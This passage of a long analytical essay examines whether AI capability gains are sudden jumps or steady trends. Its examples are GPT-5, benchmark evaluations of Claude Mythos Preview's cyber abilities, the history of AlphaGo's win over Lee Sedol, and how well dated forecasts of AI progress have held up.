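One explanation they offer is that OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so users saw the improvement in smaller steps. They also warn that their estimates for early models are especially unreliable because few benchmark results survive from that period. The comparison is therefore a reason to distrust the feeling of a jump, but it is too imprecise to show how far off that feeling is.

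An accurately measured step between two products may not be a discontinuity. GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4, and the longer analysis puts average progress at 0.42 units a year. At that rate, the gain over 2.4 years would be 1.01 units, almost exactly the measured 0.99. By this calculation, GPT-5 was a large improvement that came about when the average rate would predict, although the agreement is less impressive than it looks because both models helped determine that average.

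The scale has its own weaknesses. A single number cannot show that one model is better at code and another at interpreting images. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and the scale ignores speed and price, which affect how impressive a model feels. The size of a step also depends on the curve assumed to link capability to scores. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve.

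### A jump or a faster trend

A new point above the old trend line may be a one-time leap or the start of faster progress. In superconductors, the jump to YBa2Cu3O7 in 1987 came with a change in the rate of progress, from 0.41 degrees a year to 5.7. Someone who had seen only the first surprising material could not have known that more would follow so quickly.

Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale could detect an acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so they recommend treating a detection only as a reason to investigate. In the real data, they found that the best models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before.

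Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter method. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each predicted the later part. This limits the influence of hindsight because each curve is tested on data that was not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was two separate lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models had made a one-off jump and were also improving two to three times as fast.

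The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the other three draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because a computer can check their answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organisations so that they could use it to secure their software. The company said the model was a leap both in finding software flaws and in developing exploits (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each ability.

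For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, using a variant of Ho and colleagues' method. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Seven months is about half the length of the trend in this index, which was little more than a year old. The discontinuities of the telegraph and the atom bomb were much larger, but they broke trends that had lasted for decades or centuries. The index's short record also helps explain why the interval is so wide.

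Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI found that they were often right about the results they had seen. Some of the testing used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Both models also nearly solved several of the first tests, so those tests could not separate them. The gap became visible only when researchers published harder tests.

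The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker, because no public benchmark of that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Better models may not explain the whole rise, because the number of flaws people find also depends on how hard they look, and Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models.

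A harder test was curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already run other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

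### The British evaluation and the choice of baseline

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview directly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave the model a 32-step task on a simulated company network that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI called the result a step up at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly.

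This broadly agrees with Epoch AI's finding, but the two findings are not independent. Epoch AI's index includes AISI's tests, and the simulated networks were among the benchmarks that moved Mythos Preview furthest above the trend.

AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measured progress by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends.

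How far above the trend a model falls depends heavily on which estimate is the baseline. Suppose a new model can handle tasks four times as long as its predecessor. That is two doublings, or 16 months of progress on the November estimate and 9.4 months on the February one. If the new model is released four months after its predecessor, it is 12 months early by the first estimate and about five months early by the second.

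AISI could not say exactly how far ahead the new models were, because its tests were too easy for them. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also could not tell whether the two models were a one-off break from the earlier trend or part of a new, faster one.

The comparison group also matters. In the system card for Mythos Preview, a technical report published with the model, Anthropic measured its models' general ability on its own version of Epoch AI's scale. Progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the break in the trend as before it, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. The company warned that few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview accurately and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could change its score. It also recalculated the scale at each earlier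 release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out.

That trend includes only Anthropic's models. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger Zvi, reports an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who found that Mythos Preview broke from the trend in Anthropic's own models but not from the trend across all the leading companies. According to Naam, Claude had been well behind OpenAI's models and had moved narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that the analysis is meaningful. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also suggests that Anthropic may just have caught up, and that one data point hardly changes the best estimate of a trend.

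Anthropic's general scores could have jumped because it was catching up with other companies, without any jump for the industry. Catching up explains the exploit development result less well, because Epoch AI's index included other companies' models and Mythos Preview was still ahead of the trend.

### A straight line can cross a threshold

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made an alarmed video about Mythos Preview soon after it was announced. Critics called the video exaggerated, and in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* Wiblin put the chance that they were right at about 50%. He also argued that straight lines on graphs do not rule out huge jumps in practical impact. What society needs to do depends on how capable the models are and where the trend is heading, regardless of which model drew attention to it.

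The history of flight supports Wiblin's general point. Grace reports that the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners did not average across the Atlantic until about 1909. If it could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Steady improvement in speed and range had produced a jump in ocean crossing times equal to centuries of progress at the earlier rate. Grace thinks that people watching the separate trends could have predicted a similar jump when rockets first reached intercontinental range.

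AISI's simulated network shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The average number of completed steps rose from 16 to 22, a sizeable but unremarkable gain. But Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. Someone defending a network may care more about whether an attacker can finish than about the average.

Wiblin also cites the number of security fixes in Firefox, which rose from 25 in January to 423 in April. In a rough breakdown, he attributes the increase partly to Mythos Preview and partly to new software for directing AI models at the code. That software had already raised the monthly count when used with Opus 4.6. The increase is good evidence of practical impact but does not show how much more capable the new model was.

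People who argue from thresholds give sound advice about how to respond, but they are no longer claiming that the model's ability jumped. They also need evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. In April, Wiblin called Mythos Preview "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line, partly because iPhones are very hard to break into and partly because Anthropic had not published enough to support it. AISI's tests could not have supported it either, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

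## AlphaGo and the claim that it came ten years early

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. On the tenth anniversary, Hassabis wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the program had reached this milestone "a decade before many experts thought possible". Hassabis runs DeepMind, but people outside the company tell much the same story. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years, and experts expected grandmaster play to be at least ten years away.

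Both accounts compare the win with what experts expected. It can also be compared with the rate at which Go programs had been improving, and by most versions of that comparison AlphaGo was much less early.

### Where the ten years came from

In May 2014, Wired published a feature on computer Go by Alan Levinovitz. He asked Rémi Coulom, who had written the leading program Crazy Stone, when a computer would beat a top player without a head start. Coulom guessed maybe ten years and added that he did not like to make predictions. The website Big Think, summarizing the feature, reported that experts predicted at least ten more years, which presented one programmer's tentative guess as a minimum predicted by experts in general.

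The figure spread further in January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. The abstract of its paper in Nature described beating a professional as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions from AI researchers. Victoria Krakovna said many experts had not expected AI to crack Go in the next decade, and Francesca Rossi of IBM said researchers had not expected it so soon. All of them spoke after the result, and Conn cited no survey.

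Ten years from Coulom's interview is 2024, so AlphaGo beat Lee eight years before the date he guessed. The win was a full decade early only if experts expected it in 2026. Some may have, but Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, knew of no rigorous attempt to find out. Brundage, who studies AI policy, wrote this between the two matches. He recalled that in early 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved one form of poker, about Go, and Bowling gave it five years at most. This is also a recollection, but it shows that experts may well have been divided.

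The nearest thing to a survey took place in June 2012, at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary. The organisers expected 33 winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. During a panel, the moderator asked how long computers would need to beat strong human players at Go. Ken Thompson, an award winner who had worked on computer chess, first recalled a chess championship around 1980 where everyone but him had been too optimistic about computers. The moderator then called for a show of hands, starting at 90 years and going down in steps of ten. Quite a few people chose ten years. Only one man chose less than ten, and the audience laughed at him. He was right, as computers reached that level more than six years before the ten-year mark.

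The vote is good evidence that a room full of eminent computer scientists did not expect a win soon, but it can't support a more exact claim. Nobody recorded which hands belonged to laureates, few of whom worked on games. Some voters may have taken "ten years" to mean within ten years, and others about ten years. The voters had also just heard a respected colleague warn against optimism.

Specialists who wrote about Go before the win tended to avoid dates. In *Go-bot, Go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) reported that progress had slowed over the past few years, but they believed programs would "eventually" play as well as human grandmasters. After AlphaGo defeated Fan Hui, Schaeffer called it "a huge leap forward" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. He was praising its method, which he found simpler and more elegant than earlier ones, so the remark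 is little evidence of when he had expected a win. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) gives a more modest and probably accurate version of the received account. It gives no number and states only that most Go researchers outside DeepMind did not expect a champion-level program in the near term.

### One stone a year

Go ranks make progress fairly easy to measure. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to about 7 dan. A difference of one rank equals roughly one handicap stone, which is a free move for the weaker player at the start of the game. Professionals have their own dan ranks, from 1 to 9, which are much closer together in strength.

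*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), published more than two years before AlphaGo played Lee, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was uneven. In an annual challenge against young players, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not fall during another three-year period. Rating data were also poor until programs began playing regularly on KGS, an online Go server. But the recent figures matched the long trend. Zen, Crazy Stone's main rival, had gained close to one dan a year on KGS since 2009 and was at about 5 dan by June 2012.

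To extend this trend to Lee, a 9-dan professional, we need to put professionals and amateurs on one scale. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which plots the results of games against humans, counts each professional rank as a third of a stone. This puts a 9-dan professional at 9 dan on the amateur scale. The calculation is then:

gap in June 2012 = 9 − 5 = 4 stones

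time needed at one stone a year = 4 years

expected date = June 2016

By this baseline AlphaGo's win was three months early, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

The conversion between ratings could easily be wrong by two stones, as AlphaGo's results show. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), a blog post announcing the Fan Hui result, reports that the program beat other leading programs even after giving them four free moves. computer-go.info values a four-stone handicap at 3.5 stones. Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional after receiving a four-stone handicap, which puts it at about 5.5 dan, so AlphaGo should have been at 9 dan or above by the end of 2015. But DeepMind's ratings placed AlphaGo in the low professional range, only just above Fan Hui, whose rank of 2-dan professional converts to 6.7 dan on the same scale. The two methods differ by more than two stones.

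At one stone a year, an error of two stones moves the expected date by two years, so the win over Lee could have come anywhere from nearly two years late to just over two years early.

### Other baselines

The answer also depends on where the trend starts and how steep it is. At the end of 1997, Handtalk, then the best program, played three trainee professionals with an 11-stone handicap and won two of the games, which puts it at about 6 kyu. Zen was 5 dan in 2012, ten stones higher. That is a gain of 0.7 stones a year over fourteen and a half years, somewhat slower than Grace's figure.

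Progress then seems to have almost stopped. Zen beat a leading professional with a four-stone handicap in March 2012, and in July 2014 Schaeffer and his colleagues still chose a four-stone win to show how strong the best programs were. If we count Zen as 5 dan in mid-2012 and Crazy Stone as 5.5 dan in mid-2014, the best programs improved by only a quarter of a stone a year.

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend and estimated that programs would overtake the best humans in four years.

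| Baseline | Expected date of the win | Timing of the actual win |
|---|---|---|
| Yamashita's forecast of 2011 | 2015 | About 1 year late |
| One stone a year from Zen in mid-2012 | Mid-2016 | 3 months early |
| 0.7 stones a year from Zen in mid-2012 | Spring 2018 | 2 years early |
| One stone a year from Crazy Stone in mid-2014 | Start of 2018 | Nearly 2 years early |
| Coulom's guess of 2014 | 2024 | 8 years early |
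| A quarter of a stone a year from Crazy Stone in mid-2014 | Mid-2028 | 12 years early |

The last row shows that playing strength alone can give "ten years early" if the trend is extrapolated from only the two most recent years. It is the weakest row in the table, because its rate depends entirely on a half-stone difference between two programs, and the conversion error is several times larger than that. But the slowdown was noticeable enough that specialists remarked on it at the time. Coulom had watched his program need the same handicap year after year, so he had good reason to doubt that the old rate would return.

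### Two readings from early 2016

Brundage thought people should be slightly less impressed by AlphaGo's suddenness once they knew the resources behind it. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. The weakest version DeepMind tested used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and was at most slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. More hardware raised the program's Elo rating from about 2,200 to over 3,000, which covers the whole distance from amateur to professional. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about three games in four.

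AlphaGo also had 15 to 20 people working on it. Grace had noted that most earlier programs came from one or two people or a university group. Other programs were improving quickly once their developers added neural networks. Facebook's program, built by one or two researchers, gained two or three dan within months and reached 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen reached 7 dan in January 2016. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, and that nobody could tell whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

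Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. On 27 January 2016 he wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo had broken the trend in computer Go by at least a decade, and that this was a sign that little time might remain before far more powerful AI. He attributed the decade to DeepMind's paper, but the decade in the abstract refers to what people had expected, which is different from the trend in how well programs played. The trend figure of one stone a year was available in Grace's report, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded.

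A stronger part of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on AlphaGo having come ten years early. AlphaGo's networks played about as well as the best earlier programs without looking ahead, just by judging the position on the board. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo contained very little that was new to AI and still broke the trend in Go performance. Many small technical steps led to it, but they would not form a smooth curve on a graph of Go strength.

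The two men were partly answering different questions. Brundage wanted to know how much the methods had improved, so it makes sense to adjust for hardware and staff. Yudkowsky cared about how suddenly a program's performance could change, and a jump that came from a company using more processors would still be sudden to everyone else. To forecast the date of the win correctly in 2014, someone would also have had to predict that a large company would spend so much on a board game.

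On performance alone, Yudkowsky was right that there was a jump. AlphaGo beat Lee two months after the best version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan, two stones below Lee's rank. The four-stone handicap games suggest a larger gap. At the old rate, a gap of this size represents two to four years of progress. The essay *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* similarly calls AlphaGo a pretty big leap after a long period of gradual improvement.

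### Choosing the trend afterwards

These records support a much smaller claim than "ten years early". AlphaGo was a few years ahead of other programs, and it beat Lee at about the time the long-term trend would suggest, or perhaps two years earlier. The ten-year figure comes from what some experts expected, and nobody measured how many experts expected it.

The trend reading may also depend partly on hindsight. Had Zen kept gaining one dan a year after June 2012, it would have reached about 8.6 dan by January 2016, but its best version was at 7 dan. The field had fallen behind the trend, and AlphaGo's jump brought it back. A forecast of mid-2016 is therefore almost exactly right about the date, but partly by luck, because it misses both the slowdown and the jump that ended it.

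Anyone extending a trend also has to choose which one, and the choice is much easier after the event. Grace gave a rate of progress in Go but no date for a win over the best players. A reader who now extends her trend from 2012 knows that the slowdown of the next few years was temporary. Nobody knew that in 2014, when it was defensible to extend either the thirty-year trend or the two-year one.

Yamashita made his forecast five years before the result, so the result can't have influenced it. But Brundage brought the forecast up after Fan Hui's defeat, when it looked accurate, and he conceded that Yamashita would probably have pushed the date back if he had redone it in 2015.

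Brundage's predictions are unusually well documented because he later searched his old tweets for them and published the bad ones too. On 6 January 2015, he wrote that DeepMind would probably make big progress on Go in 2015 or 2016. He based this on a recent paper that applied neural networks to the game, not on a graph of ratings. Five days earlier, he had predicted which video games DeepMind would master, a prediction he later called misguided and vague. By 1 March 2016, he knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui and had just argued that this was not very surprising. That day, he gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of beating Lee.

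## What dated forecasts of AI progress show

Brundage's 65% forecast for AlphaGo concerned a single match, but people draw much broader lessons from such cases. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect" and that safety measures fall behind as a result. A stronger claim is that AI progress always surprises the experts. Both claims can be tested against scored forecasts, including those that predicted too much progress.

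In early 2017 Brundage published forecasts with a confidence level for each, and a year later he scored the eleven that had come due. Seven were right. In the other four he had expected more progress than there was. He had given 70% to two of these, superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, a hard Atari game, and an impressive advance in transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to help it with another). He had given 60% to the other two, human-level speech recognition and a deep learning program finishing in the top three of a StarCraft tournament.

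Brundage calculated a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. He included a minor forecast that he had said he would leave out, and without it the score is 0.21. He was only a little overconfident, since his confidence levels implied about 7.75 correct forecasts, slightly more than he got. He did best where he could extend the trend on a graph, as when he gave an 80% chance that the median Atari score would be between 300% and 500% of a professional tester's. The best system reached 434%. He did worse when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a sense that a field was "hot".

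### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which forecasters missed by a wide margin in the other direction. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting site Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks every June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and the ability to classify images altered to fool the program.

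The table shows the first year's results alongside those of a later AI Digest survey, in which 421 people forecast scores for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
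| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |

The MATH and MMLU results for 2022 both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecast for MATH was 12.7%, and the best score was about 7% until Google's Minerva model raised it to 50.3%. Google published that result on the day of the deadline, so with a deadline one day earlier, the forecast would have been too high instead of too low.

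The forecast was still poor, because the forecasters had thought a score near 50% was almost impossible so soon. Paying forecasters more did not solve the problem either. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a 2026 forecast. The score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Some forecasters did better in the next round. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports June 2023 results of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts Steinhardt had registered a year earlier, so he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

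Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. In 2022 he had concluded that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He based this mostly on hallway conversations, and no such researchers had registered predictions. A year later he compared formal forecasts and ranked AI experts above generalists. Steinhardt notes that experts who choose to register a forecast may be unusually well informed, but hallway remarks are also weak evidence of what an expert would predict after some thought.

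The experts' forecasts came from a 2022 tournament of 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on general forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that experts gave the eventual outcomes probabilities of 21.4% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 43.5% on QuALITY, a reading test. Superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, respectively.

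Both groups therefore leaned towards slower progress, but the experts can't have been very surprised by an outcome they thought 43.5% likely. The three results are also less independent than they look, because improvements in the same language models raised all three scores.

A person who took part in both the tournament and the Hypermind contest commented under Steinhardt's review that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

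By the time of the AI Digest survey, forecasters could predict benchmark scores fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) found that the median forecast was close to the result on most of the five benchmarks, too low on Cybench and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test. However, the survey covered only one year, and its participants were not typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

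### Lists of milestones

In a milestone question, the forecaster predicts when AI will first do something. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 machine learning researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by June 2023. He counted six milestones that came early and six that came late or were overdue. The researchers' date for AI writing a good high school history essay was 2023, which he judged exactly right.

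The count is approximate. Alexander marks two of the early milestones, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video, as achieved in his first table but not in his later ones. Without them, only four were early. The dates in his first table also give seven or eight late milestones, depending on whether a miss of half a year counts. On any of these counts, some milestones came earlier than the researchers predicted and others came later. Most of the early milestones involved language or speech, while the overdue ones included folding laundry and winning at Angry Birds.

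Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, tested more directly whether the experts' forecasts were consistently too early or too late. He judged that they had expected nine milestones by the time of scoring and that ten had happened. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.19, then 0.21 after a reader's challenge led him to change two verdicts. Moving all their dates closer by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.29, whereas it should have improved if the experts had consistently expected progress to be slower than it was. Moving the dates further away also worsened it, to 0.26.

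These scores cover only the first seven years, but the experts expected some of the mathematics milestones much later. Their median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066, so a score from 2023 cannot show whether that forecast was far too late.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, using the same questions. This time Alexander, scoring the forecasts in mid-2023, counted nine milestones that came early and none that came late. That comparison is unfair to the 2022 respondents, because their earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could yet be late.

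Stronger evidence suggests that the 2022 forecasts were poor. The experts had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If their probabilities were accurate, one would expect about three such cases at most among all 32 milestones. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the experts' forecast for that was 2027. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five more milestones that the experts had expected to take four to ten years.

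Surprisingly, experts surveyed in 2016 forecast AI progress well, but those surveyed in 2022 did badly. Only 45 of the 740 people in the second survey had taken part in the first, but Alexander suspects that both groups shared a habit. When asked about a task of medium difficulty, people may name an interval that sounds reasonable, such as six years, whatever the current date. If AI then achieves the task in 2022, a six-year forecast made in 2016 is right, while the same forecast made in 2022 is six years too late. This habit alone would have moved the median milestone date six years later between the surveys, but it moved only three. The success of the 2016 forecasts may therefore have been partly luck.

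### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a six-problem contest for high school students. In November 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the next four contests, and Yudkowsky estimated at least 16%. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records both forecasts. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems, just enough for gold. In the 2022 tournament, experts had estimated an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold by then, and superforecasters 2.3%.

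Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but one event can only show so much. Christiano measured the difference in bits, using the ratio of the probabilities that the two men gave to what happened:

if an AI won gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

if none did: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought gold unlikely. Their Brier penalties were 0.71 and 0.85, respectively, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. The experts in the tournament were surprised, but a few people had put the chance of gold close to 50%. One early trader on the prediction site Manifold reported betting the chance of gold down from 58% to 40%.

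The result also depended on which problems the organisers chose. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the models solved were unusually easy as a set, and earlier systems could handle problems of that difficulty. The sixth was exceptionally hard, and neither model solved it. Christiano had foreseen that an AI with four chances might get a favourable set of problems, and he put the probability of its solving the hardest one at only 4%. The models' main achievement in 2025 was reliability, since they had to write five complete proofs with a single submission.

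Christiano had also written down how he would update his forecasts if an AI won gold. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to about 50%. He wrote this before the result, so hindsight could not have shaped these updates, but they may have been too large for a gold medal won on an easy set of problems.

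### Revenue, risk and public concern

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have been both too low and too high. The 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

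An outdated starting point explains part of the revenue miss. The survey's $4.7 billion baseline relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the total had reached about $6.4 billion by December. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the later figure gives only $19.2 billion, so Epoch AI concludes that forecasters mainly underestimated growth.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that ends in superintelligence, mostly predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than predicted, though its revenue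 was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

The 2022 tournament helps rule out general caution about technology as an explanation for the misses on AI, because the same participants were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, covering AI, climate, weapons and other subjects, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

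The record therefore supports the claim that forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated progress in language and mathematics, but it contradicts the broader claim that experts are always surprised by how fast AI moves. Forecasters have been most accurate about benchmark scores with a recent trend to extend. They have made larger errors about milestones, predicting some too early and others too late. Too few questions about real-world effects have been scored to show whether those forecasts tend to be too fast or too slow.

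Metaculus's record fits part of this pattern. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who worked at Metaculus, report in *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* that its forecasters did better on AI questions with numerical answers than on yes-or-no questions, where their Brier score was 0.207.

### When wording decides the score

Brundage's review shows how much loose wording can affect a forecaster's score. He marked his prediction of something "really impressive" in transfer learning wrong after consulting a specialist. He also marked his StarCraft forecast wrong because the best deep learning program came fourth, although he had predicted only "progress" in the heading. A generous judge could have marked both correct, which would have improved his score from 0.21 to 0.16.

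A strict judge could instead have rejected three of Brundage's Atari forecasts, because the system that broke the records used far more computing power than earlier ones. That would have worsened his score to 0.30. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, so his eleven forecasts could be rated better or worse than chance depending on how those three are judged.

Descriptions of social change leave even more room for interpretation. *AI 2027* said that by mid-2025 coding and research agents would be "beginning to transform their professions". The AI Futures Project graded this as fairly accurate, citing the coding agent Claude Code, which was earning more than $500 million a year. A sceptic could point to a randomised trial, mentioned in the same review, in which programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Both facts are relevant, but *AI 2027* never specified what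 would count as beginning to transform a profession.

A numerical forecast can have the same problem if people disagree about what to measure. Soon after Steinhardt's second round, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. One commenter argued that this should not count because many mathematics contests ban calculators. Another found no such rule in the Metaculus question. Progress since June was almost 15 points if the result counted and close to zero if it did not. Some of the forecasters may never have seen the condition that determined whether it counted.

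Christiano and Yudkowsky dealt with a similar problem in advance. The official challenge that inspired their bet required the winning AI to be open source, but Yudkowsky specified that his 16% was for the technical ability, whether or not anyone released the system. When unreleased models won gold, they did not need to argue about that condition, and a comment on the bet reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

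The wording of the question matters most in forecasts of human-level AI. In 2016 Grace asked some experts when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. Other experts were asked first about particular jobs and then about when machines could do all occupations better and more cheaply. Their median was 2138, although Grace had intended the two questions to be nearly equivalent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the medians in a later survey were 2047 and 2116. If such machines arrive in the 2040s, writers will be able to cite that survey as proof either that experts saw them coming or that experts were wrong by seventy years.

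## Competing explanations of emergent abilities

Forecasters who underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022 may have had an excuse. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that nobody could have predicted some abilities of large models just by extrapolating from the scores of smaller ones. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on tests of such an ability stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance.

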